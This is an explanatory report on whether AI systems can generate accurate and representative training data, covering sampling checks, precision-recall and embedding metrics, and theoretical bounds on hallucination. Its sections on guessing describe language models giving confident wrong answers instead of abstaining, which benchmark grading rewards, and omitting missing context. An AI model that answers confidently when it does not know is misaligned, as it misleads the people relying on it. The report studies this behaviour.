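# Can AI Systems Generate Accurate and Representative Training Data, and When?

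## What does it mean for generated data to be accurate and representative?

Synthetic data is data that a model or program produces, rather than data recorded from people or the world. The practice is older than language models. In 1987 the developers of Navlab, an experimental self-driving vehicle, trained it partly on 1,200 artificial road images. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed synthetic census records, so that researchers could study the population without seeing any real household's answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce synthetic data on a much larger scale, including much of the text used to train other language models. The data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company Arcee's Trinity models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).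 The largest of those models trained on 17 trillion tokens in all.

Generated text is useful for training if its examples are correct and the collection as a whole resembles what the trained model will encounter in use. These requirements are separate because of how a language model learns.

### How a language model learns, and where generated text comes in

Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set out, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters Θ so as to maximise

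Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

that is, the sum over all tokens uᵢ of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given the k tokens before it. One property of this formula matters a good deal here. Suppose a phrase occurs many times in the text, and one continuation follows it 70% of the time, another 25% and another 5%. The probabilities that maximise the sum are then 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. So pretraining pushes a model to reproduce the frequencies of its training text, whatever they happen to be.

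The later stages, together called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it learns from its own attempts. The model tries a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes those that scored above the others more likely. Many developers also add a phase before post-training that uses more specialised text, such as code and mathematics. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) calls this phase midtraining.

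The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open model, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining. The model's fine-tuning recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses, has 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs. If the examples average a thousand tokens each, they contain about one token for every 2,800 in pretraining.

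Developers use generated text at every one of these stages. The practice is best established in post-training, where, as *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes, they want a lot of data for narrow purposes and human annotation is slow or costly. In midtraining, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the specialised data behind OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, as primarily synthetic. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, including synthetic web text and questions that a model wrote from Wikipedia articles. For the chat fine-tuning data, NVIDIA took opening prompts from collections of real conversations, had a language model write several candidate replies, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. A language model then played the user to continue the conversation.

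In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and the problems may be synthetic too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes financial questions that a model wrote from American companies' stock-market filings. NVIDIA checked the questions, measured their difficulty, and sent each to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning accordingly. The models in *It's All Training* (2026), the largest with 13 billion parameters, instead learn everything in a single training stage, from a synthetic corpus built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

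In this report, the generator is the model that writes the synthetic data, and the student is the model that trains on it. The literature often calls the generator the teacher. The two may be the same model or successive versions of one. The target distribution is the set of real cases the student should handle, together with how often each occurs.

### Why developers want it

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that training sets would reach the size of all public human text between 2026 and 2032. Text is already scarce for many languages and kinds of document. NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English documents, because many of these languages have little natural text. A training stage that used a small selection of this material along with natural text raised the model's scores on five Indian-language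 benchmarks by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the synthetic text. In any language, people seldom write down each step of their reasoning, and almost nobody publishes a log of every command and search used in a piece of office work.

The older motive for generating training data is cost. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, cite a comparison on the simple task of deciding whether a film review is positive. Having people label 3,000 sentences cost $221 to $300 and took about 1,000 minutes, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, produced the same number for $14.37 in 46 minutes. But a classifier trained on the human-labelled set reached 88% accuracy, and one trained on twice as many GPT-3 examples reached only 76%. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so these figures tell us little about current models,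 but they do show that cheaper examples are not necessarily better value, because a classifier may learn less from them. When labels must come from doctors or lawyers, generating the data saves much more per example, but errors are also much harder to notice.

Privacy is another reason. A hospital that cannot share its patients' notes might instead share generated notes with the same medical patterns. But a generator can reproduce passages of the private text it was trained on, as van Duijn and colleagues warn. The usual remedy, differential privacy, limits how much the output may change when one person's record is added or removed. This makes rare conditions harder to represent. If only one patient has an illness, the generator cannot learn much about it, because that patient's record can hardly influence the output.

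Finally, some cases, such as near-collisions between cars, are too rare or too dangerous to record in large numbers. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mentions safety-critical scenarios for self-driving cars. Generating such cases is perhaps the most attractive use of synthetic data, but the generator also has the fewest real examples of them to work from.

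### A support desk

A single example is accurate if its answer, label or statement is right. A dataset is representative if the kinds of case in it occur in about the same proportions as in the target distribution. Inspecting examples one at a time can't establish that a dataset is representative, because that depends on the proportions across the whole dataset.

Suppose a company wants to train a customer support assistant. Of the real requests, 70% are routine (a forgotten password), 25% are unusual (a refund for an order split across two accounts) and 5% are rare but critical (a battery that has begun to smoke). The company uses a generator to produce 10,000 requests with answers, and 2% of the answers are wrong.

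| Kind of request | Real share | Generated share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| Unusual | 25% | 5% | −20 points |
| Critical | 5% | 0% | −5 points |

The set is 98% accurate, but its proportions don't match reality. A common measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the proportions: ½ × (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.25. To match reality, the company would have to replace 2,500 routine examples, a quarter of the set, with 2,000 unusual and 500 critical ones.

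Coverage is the share of the target distribution that the generated data reaches at all. Here it is 95%, since critical requests are missing. The distinction between proportions and coverage matters in practice because the company can correct the shortage of unusual requests, up to a point, by counting each of the 500 examples five times, but no weighting can make up for having no critical requests. The distance from the target doesn't distinguish between these two problems. A set with 45% routine, 50% unusual and 5% critical requests is also at distance 0.25, but most support managers would much rather have it because it contains every kind of case.

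The 98% is also an average over a set in which almost all cases are easy. If all 200 wrong answers fall among the 500 unusual requests, then the student learns from wrong answers on 40% of those requests. Errors and gaps can both be concentrated in the tail, the many rare cases that together make up a small but often important part of a distribution.

Suppose the trained student answers 98% of routine requests correctly, 90% of unusual ones and 20% of critical ones. It scores 97.6% on new requests from the same generator but 92.1% on real requests, and it mishandles four out of five reports of smoking batteries. The company will learn this from its customers, because its synthetic test set has the same gap as its training set. If the student later generates training data for its own successor, that data will have the gap too, which is one way the decline known as model collapse can happen.

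Data can also be representative but inaccurate. Suppose the company takes 10,000 real requests from its log and uses a model that gets 30% wrong to answer them. The proportions are perfect, the distance is zero and the coverage is complete, but the student will learn many wrong answers.

Real projects can produce unrepresentative data even when nearly every example is correct. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the Russian company Yandex taught a model to use long documents by generating questions together with documents that contained the answers. The model came to rely too heavily on whatever documents it received. When Yandex put irrelevant documents in front of factual questions, scores fell by 30–40% relative to the same questions with no documents. The training set had left out searches that return nothing useful, and adding such cases cut the drop to 10%.

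Yandex found a smaller instance in questions about people's ages. The generated answers always gave both the correct age and the date of birth. Each answer is true, but a student model trained on enough of them may learn to treat the birth date as part of an age, and answer with a year when asked how old someone was.

### How representative the data must be depends on the aim

Whether synthetic data should copy real proportions depends on whether it is meant to teach a skill, teach facts or imitate a population.

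To learn a skill, such as programming or handling a dangerous fault, the student needs correct examples of every kind of case, but often not in the proportions in which those cases really occur. The reason is clearest in reinforcement learning. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA had the model attempt each problem 16 times. Methods of this type reward an attempt for doing better than the others in its group, so the student learns nothing from a problem that all 16 attempts solve or that none solve. Because a faithful sample of what users ask would be full of problems the model can already solve, NVIDIA selected problems by difficulty. To teach the use of image tools, it kept only questions that are nearly impossible without them. It also compared its financial questions with a list of task categories and generated more where it found gaps.

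Departures of this kind are routine in other stages too. For the legal part of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data, NVIDIA sorted paragraphs of court decisions into seven functions, such as facts, rule and conclusion, and evened out the number of examples of each, although real judgments are far less balanced. Adding the legal datasets to a smaller model's training raised its average on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from the balancing. In *It's All Training*, 20% of the question-and-answer rows written to teach encyclopedic knowledge call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. That share is a design choice, not an estimate of how often real questions are unanswerable. Without such rows, every question in the corpus would have a confident answer, and the student model would learn to always answer confidently.

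Oversampling emergencies helps the student learn how to handle them but distorts its estimate of how common they are. Say the company running the support desk raises critical requests from 5% of the training set, their real frequency, to 30%, so that the student gets plenty of practice. A message then arrives whose wording is three times as likely in a critical request as in any other. At the real frequencies, the probability that it is critical is about 14%. A student that has absorbed the frequencies of its training set will estimate 56%, and will call out the emergency team for many minor problems, such as warm laptops. If the student needs to learn both how to handle emergencies and how common they are, the developer has to correct the frequencies afterwards or teach them separately.

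Data for teaching facts has different requirements. Accuracy comes first, because a student model can't work out the correct date from a false one. Coverage comes next. When Yandex looked for web pages that would have helped its model answer factual questions, more than 60% of those it found were missing from its training corpus. Some had never been collected, and filters had removed others. The models in *It's All Training* do well on the facts in their chosen Wikipedia articles but lag on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, as one would expect from a narrow source. Proportions also matter, but they should be set so that each fact recurs often enough for the model to retain it, rather than to match the world. When Yandex moved its factual material into a much larger corpus, the expected gains failed to appear, which the company attributed to each useful fact now making up a smaller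 share of the whole. It responded by restating more of the facts in varied forms, starting from documents chosen for their factual content.

Imitating a population is the aim that strictly requires the right proportions. For example, a company may want simulated customers to test a new assistant, or a researcher may want simulated survey respondents. Accuracy in the ordinary sense hardly applies here. Neither a simulated customer who loses patience after two messages nor one who stays polite for twenty is wrong individually, but the dataset is wrong if their proportions don't match the population's. Generators are poorly suited to this because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, they over-represent the majority patterns in their training data and tend to leave out less common perspectives.

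The same technique can therefore be adequate for one aim and useless for another. The simulated users in Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat data followed strategies that NVIDIA's developers wrote by hand, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. This is a sensible way to give an assistant practice with people who push back, but it doesn't show how many real users do.

Test data usually needs to represent a population, even when the developer chose to train on skewed data, because a test score predicts performance in use only if the test resembles that use. Yandex took the topics for its harder factual benchmark from anonymised requests to its own assistant. It reasoned that encyclopedias do not fully reflect what people discuss with a language model, and that search queries are shorter and often call for a different type of answer. Human editors then wrote the questions and grading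 criteria, since many of the real requests had no clearly correct answer.

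## How can one tell whether a generated dataset matches its target?

A developer can estimate a dataset's error rate by checking some of its examples, but can judge its proportions only by comparing the whole set with a sample of real cases. Researchers have several ways to make that comparison, but all of them can miss important gaps.

### Checking a sample for errors

The simplest test is to draw examples at random and have a competent person check them. Suppose the company with the support desk checks 200 of its 10,000 generated requests and finds 4 wrong answers. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. But only about 10 of the 200 will be unusual requests, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. It is better to sort the examples by kind first and check a fixed number of each.

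Programs can check some properties of every example. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write sentences and their grammatical trees, which record the word that each word depends on. About 28% of the links needed structural repairs to form valid trees. They also removed near-duplicates, and for the grammatical tasks they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as they needed. Such checks are easy to run and don't require a sample of real data, but a tree can pass them and still be wrong for its sentence.

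Many developers leave the checking to a judge, a language model that scores each example. Even a perfect judge can't detect a fault in the proportions if it rates examples one at a time. Let s(x) be the score of example x and Q(x) its share of the generated set. The average score is then

Σ Q(x) s(x),

and the real shares appear nowhere in it. If well-written routine and critical requests both score 9 out of 10, a set without a single critical request averages 9, and so does a perfectly proportioned one. Human raters have the same limitation. Standard protocols have them rate texts singly or in pairs, which leaves diversity unevaluated, as Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. A judge that read the whole dataset might notice repetition. But to notice that smoking batteries are missing, it would have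 to know that customers report them.

### How many real cases does the comparison need?

If a kind of case has frequency p, the chance that n random real cases include none of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, n must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

or roughly 3/p. For a case that occurs once in a thousand, this gives 2,995, so about 3,000 real cases. The support desk's critical requests, at 5%, are much easier to find: 59 real requests are enough.

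One real example shows that a kind of request exists, but it is little evidence of how common that kind is. The developer needs about 96,000 real requests to estimate a frequency of one in a thousand to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence. The tail also contains many kinds of request. If 50 different problems each make up a thousandth of all requests, together they account for 5% of requests, but a sample of 3,000 will miss two or three of the problems on average.

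The basic obstacle is that developers often generate data because they have few real cases, which leaves them little to check the generated data against. A developer with 300 real cases has a 26% chance of having seen even one example of a type that makes up one in a thousand cases.

A small real sample can also make an accurate generated dataset look inaccurate. If a target had 1,000 equally common kinds of case, two random real samples of 1,000 cases each would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.52 by chance alone. A developer should therefore measure how far apart two real samples are before deciding that a generated one is too far from the real data.

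### Precision and recall between distributions

A single distance doesn't tell the developer what is wrong. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, proposed separating two kinds of failure. Let P be the real distribution and Q the generated one, and let the support of a distribution be the set of all cases that occur in it. In the simplest version,

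precision = Q(support of P) and recall = P(support of Q).

Precision is the share of generated examples that could have come from the real distribution. Recall, or coverage, is the share of real cases that the generator could have produced. Every request in the support desk's set is of a real kind, so its precision is 100%. Its recall is 95%.

Neither number reflects the surplus of routine requests. For this, Sajjadi and colleagues defined a whole curve of precision and recall values, one pair for each positive number λ:

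precision(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)), recall(λ) = precision(λ)/λ.

The support desk example illustrates a point on the curve. Suppose the company discards routine examples to bring the mix closer to the right proportion. It keeps all 500 unusual requests and 1,400 routine ones, which together make up 19% of its set and correctly represent 95% of real requests. This gives a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.95, the point at λ = 0.2. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance, here 0.75. Both reach 1 at the same point only if the set matches the target exactly.

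To test the idea, Sajjadi and colleagues took real images of five classes and compared them with sets containing between one and ten classes. They also computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular score that compares the averages and spreads of two image sets after a neural network has converted each image into numbers. This score was similar for the set missing one class and the set with one extra class. The new curves differed between the two sets because the missing class lowered recall and the extra class lowered precision.

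### Distances between embedded texts

Long texts almost never repeat word for word, so researchers can't compare datasets by counting how often each text occurs. Instead, they use a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar texts get similar embeddings, so researchers can treat each embedding as a point in space and measure the distances between points.

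Le Bronnec and colleagues estimated precision and recall from 4,000 real and 4,000 generated texts, each represented as a point. They drew a ball around each real point, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest real neighbour, and treated the combined balls as the support of the real distribution. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside this support. For recall, they drew balls around the generated points in the same way and calculated the share of real points inside them. The estimates levelled off at about 3,000 texts per set.

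An example with news articles shows why it is useful to measure precision and recall separately. The real set contained world news and sport. One comparison set had only world news, and another had world news, sport, business and technology in equal parts. MAUVE, a widely used single score for generated text, was almost identical for the two comparison sets, but precision and recall showed that the first was too narrow and the second too broad.

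Cruder measures are easier to compute but more likely to give a poor match a high score. One compares only the average embedding of each dataset, so a thousand near-copies of one average text could score almost perfectly. *SynAE* (2026) found that in generated test cases for agents that use software tools, adding more real examples to the generator's prompt brought the vocabulary closer to that of the real data but did not necessarily improve overall quality.

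Another approach is to train a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones. If it does no better than chance, the sets are hard to distinguish. But Sajjadi and colleagues warn that a classifier may succeed by finding one trivial difference, such as a barely visible artefact in generated images. Generated support requests with unusually tidy punctuation would fail this test even if they included each type of request in the right proportion.

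*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that the ball method can fail to detect that two distributions are identical, and that outliers distort it. A real example that is an outlier lies far from its neighbours, so its ball is very large, and many poor generated examples may fall inside it.

Several groups have proposed fixes. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six such measures of fidelity (how realistic the examples are) and six of diversity (how much of the real distribution they cover) on simple artificial data where they knew what a good measure should show. All twelve failed many of the tests. In one test, the real and generated sets differed completely in one dimension but matched in many others, and no measure detected the difference because the matching dimensions outweighed it. In another,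 nine of ten clusters gradually disappeared from the generated data at the same time, and three of the six diversity measures failed to track the loss properly. Scores also changed with the size of the dataset, in many cases even at around 10,000 examples.

Räisä and colleagues argue that these artificial tests are useful because a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They conclude that imperfect measures can help rank datasets, but that none can establish that a dataset is good in absolute terms. This limitation matters most for rare cases. A report of a smoking battery may differ from a complaint about a warm laptop in only a few words, so their embeddings may be close, and the ball method could count smoking batteries as covered even if the generator has never produced such a report.

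### Does a diversity score predict what a student learns?

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, tested whether such scores say anything about training. Their scores use three average distances:

- A is the distance from a generated text to the nearest text in a reference set.
- W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least distance one would have to move the generated texts so that every reference text receives its proper share.
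- κ is the distance between two randomly chosen reference texts.

The scores are then

fidelity = exp(−A/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − A)/κ).

Fidelity is high when every generated text is close to some reference text, even if all are close to the same one. Diversity falls when matching the reference set's proportions requires pairing generated texts with reference texts further away than their nearest ones. If the support desk's three kinds of request are equally far apart, its dataset has a fidelity of 1 and a diversity of 0.57. But the set with 45% routine, 50% unusual and 5% critical requests also has a diversity of 0.57, so a dataset with the wrong proportions can have the same diversity score as one that is missing a kind of request.

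For their main experiment, the researchers used GSM8K, a collection of about 8,800 school mathematics problems written by people. They chose between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems as seeds, and GPT-4.1 wrote variations on them, with 999 per seed for the smallest selection and 9 per seed for the largest. The seven datasets were therefore about the same size, but the number of seeds ranged from about 7 to about 740. A stronger model wrote the solutions. The pipeline checked that each answer was a positive whole number, but not that it was correct. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K's test problems.

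Diversity correlated very strongly with the students' accuracy (+0.973). This is good evidence that the diversity score can detect narrowness that affects accuracy, but it comes from only seven datasets, which the researchers designed to differ in diversity. The correlation between fidelity and accuracy was −0.670 and not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant, because it hardly varied between the datasets. The benefit of diversity may depend on the student, since a larger model with 3 billion parameters did well even with some of the narrower datasets.

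Wang and colleagues could not use the human-written problems as the reference set, because the scores would have mixed up differences in writing style with differences in the problems themselves. They had the generator rewrite every training problem once and used the rewrites as the reference. This worked because they had the full human collection to rewrite, which a developer short of real data would not have.

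### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

The most direct test is to train a student model on the synthetic data and measure its performance on unseen real cases. If there is enough real data, the developer can train an identical student on it for comparison. Lago and colleagues did this for four language tasks, using generators of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Scores are out of 100, and the ranges cover the generators that produced usable data.

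| Task | Trained on generated data | Trained on human data |
|---|---|---|
| Rating sentiment on five levels | 38.3–43.0 | 58.1 |
| Identifying emotions in tweets | 26.4–40.8 | 59.0 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 71.9–82.2 | 93.0 |
| Drawing grammatical trees | 8.5–24.9 | 93.2 |

These generators are far weaker than the best current models, so we can infer little from the gaps about what is now possible, but the gaps do show how much this test can reveal. Van Duijn and colleagues note that measures computed on the data alone are only proxies for its usefulness.

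The test has limits too. A developer can't tell from a low score whether the cause is wrong answers, missing cases or an unnatural style. An average score can hide failures on rare cases, as it did for the support desk's student. The generator may also have trained on a public benchmark and reproduced parts of it, which raises the student's score without making the data more representative.

Training a student on every candidate dataset takes a lot of compute, and testing the students on real cases requires labels. *SynQuE* (2025) instead ranks synthetic datasets by comparing them with a small unlabelled sample of real data. Its rankings correlated moderately to strongly with students' later performance, and they were more reliable when the real sample was larger.

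*RoSE* (2025) evaluates generators without human test data by training a small model on each generator's output and testing it on the output of the others. The scores correlated at about 0.6 with performance on human-labelled tests, a stronger correlation than that of measures computed on the data alone. That may be enough to choose between generators, but the comparison cannot detect cases that all of them leave out. More specialised tests count exact matches with typical answers or score the realism of simulated users.

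### Following how a student learns each example

A developer can also watch the student's loss on each example during training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label, so it falls as the student learns. Lago and colleagues summarise this history in three numbers. Confidence is the average probability of the correct label during training, variability is the standard deviation of that probability, and correctness is the share of training steps at which the student's top answer matches the label. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones are low on both, and ambiguous ones have high variability.

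This gives information about individual examples that a single score for the dataset can't. For instance, Gemma 27B, the largest generator in the study, produced a realistic mix of easy, hard and ambiguous examples for sentiment, but no hard ones for emotions. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect, even when the researchers asked for ambiguous examples.

The method also showed that easy generated examples are less useful than easy human ones. Students trained on only the third of the human sentiment examples with the highest confidence still scored 56.5, while those trained on the corresponding third of the generated examples scored between 17.6 and 38.6.

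But poor data can also produce a realistic learning pattern. The sentiment examples from Llama 3.1 closely matched the human pattern, yet a student trained on them scored 40.7, compared with 58.1 for one trained on human data. One possible reason is that the three numbers measure how well the student learns the labels it is given. If a generator consistently labels mild praise as strong praise, the student can learn this mistake as easily as it would learn the correct labels.

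### What developers rarely measure

Most published work on synthetic data uses few of these tests. In *The LLM Data Auditor*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined fifteen representative works, eight on text and seven on mathematics, code and logic. Five of the seven explicitly measured whether answers were valid, which is easy when a program can check them. None of the eight text works had a dedicated measure of validity. Only two of the fifteen explicitly checked for overlap with public benchmarks, so improvements on those benchmarks may partly reflect leaked test questions. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues don't present it as an estimate for the whole field.

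According to the survey's tables, none of the fifteen works explicitly measured diversity, and six covered it partially. The diversity measures that the survey recommends for text cannot show whether a dataset is representative, because they compare generated texts only with one another. Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that a model producing random words would get a perfect score on one such measure.

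## Why do generated examples contain errors, and how much do the errors matter?

A language model can write false statements even if it learns well from text that contains no mistakes. Pretraining rewards the model for matching the frequencies in its training text, and for some kinds of fact it can do this without distinguishing true statements from false ones. Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Mistakes in the training text add more errors, because models often repeat them.

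### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules, so a model that has learned the rules can get new cases right. Arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, don't follow from anything else in the training text, so a model can only guess at the ones it hasn't seen.

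According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of future observations that will be new roughly equals the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If half of the posts about lunch in the training text describe a lunch that no other post mentions, then about half of the next lunch posts from the same source will describe lunches that aren't in the training text.

The argument also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that probability in natural text. Half of natural lunch posts are new, so about half of a calibrated model's lunch posts must describe lunches that aren't in its training data. The model can't distinguish the few of these lunches that happened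 from the many more that didn't, so nearly all of these posts will be false.

In its simplest form, the resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here M is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, C is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The bound assumes the unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. With M = 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model (C = 0), a million plausible falsehoods for every true fact, and a million documents, the bound is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so the model must hallucinate at least about 49% of the time. Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody can prove a minimum rate much higher than M for all such models.

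More training text doesn't necessarily help, because in many natural collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. But the argument doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times. The title of a research article usually appears in several indexes and on its authors' web pages, so invented references probably have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

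These bounds also depend on their assumptions. *Innovation*, a 2026 analysis of the bounds, shows that one version, which doesn't assume that unseen facts are equally frequent, has an error term that grows with the training set. Once the training set is large enough, that version no longer rules anything out.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations. When they varied how many facts appeared only once, hallucination changed as the theory predicts, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). They also reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating the model so that it concentrated on facts it had learned well. This remedy has a drawback for synthetic data, because a generator that keeps to the facts it has learned well will produce fewer examples from the tail.

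### From birthdays to other errors

The 2023 bound says nothing about birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term 300F/H is already 0.82. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a bound that does cover them, and that allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". If s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then for birthdays

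error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ is again a measure of miscalibration. If 20% of 100 million examples are one-off birthdays, a calibrated model will get at least 18% wrong.

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. It uses a hypothetical test in which half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test. If the model hasn't learned a fifth of the birthdays, it must either reject the true statements about those people or accept the false ones, and each group makes up a tenth of the test. Its error rate is therefore about 10%, and its rate of false output is at least about 20%.

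The same reasoning applies to models that are too weak for a task. Language models of the 1980s often chose each word based only on the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The chance that it continues with "her mind" is the same for both sentences, as is the chance of "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half of the time.

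Better models can avoid some errors, such as miscounting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found the single D. But reasoning can't reveal arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. To avoid errors on these, a model must look up the answer or decline to give one.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

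Neither bound makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated in the sense the bounds require. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

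Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a 10% chance of being correct, guessing therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading.

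They propose that test instructions state a confidence target t, and that each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer with a probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so guessing pays only if the model is more than 90% sure. The argument explains why developers have an incentive to build models that guess, though it doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from that incentive.

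A developer who asks a generator for 10,000 questions with answers creates a similar problem, because the request doesn't allow the generator to abstain. Discarding answers that sound unsure doesn't help much. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a filter that removed hedged answers would discard many correct answers and keep most of the wrong ones.

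Questions that lack necessary context also lead to confident errors. When models answered such questions without asking for clarification, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers. Generated questions can easily have this fault, because the generator may write a question about a particular product or date without naming it.

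### How often do current models guess?

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing by AI models with a test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources on subjects such as law, health and software. The models can't search for answers and are told to answer only if they are confident. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

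Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + unanswered questions).

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. The rate varies widely among leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall ability index, but it guesses more often when it doesn't know.

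Knowing how many answers of each kind a model gives is more useful for synthetic data. We can calculate this for three of the models from their accuracy or net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
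| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

If a developer had these models write facts from memory, Gemini 4 Argon would produce the most accurate set and Claude Opus 5.5 the largest number of true facts. The developer would have to choose between accuracy and coverage, or find a way to remove the wrong answers from the larger set. These figures don't estimate the error rate in ordinary synthetic data, because Artificial Analysis selects questions that leading models find difficult, and most developers can give a generator documents to work from.

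### Can a generator be both correct and complete?

Language generation in the limit, a field of theoretical computer science, studies whether any generator could avoid this choice. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as all correct answers to support requests. The generator has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. After seeing examples from the target, it must learn to produce new strings that also belong to it. Any string it produces outside the target counts as a hallucination.

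Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, define two goals for a generator as its number of training examples grows:

- Consistency means that the probability that it can output an invalid string, or merely repeat a training example, goes to 0.
- Breadth means that the probability that it can output every valid string outside its training set goes to 1.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that consistency alone is possible for any list of languages. Kalavasis and colleagues then proved that for most lists, no generator in a large class, including models that predict one token at a time, can achieve both consistency and breadth if it sees only valid examples.

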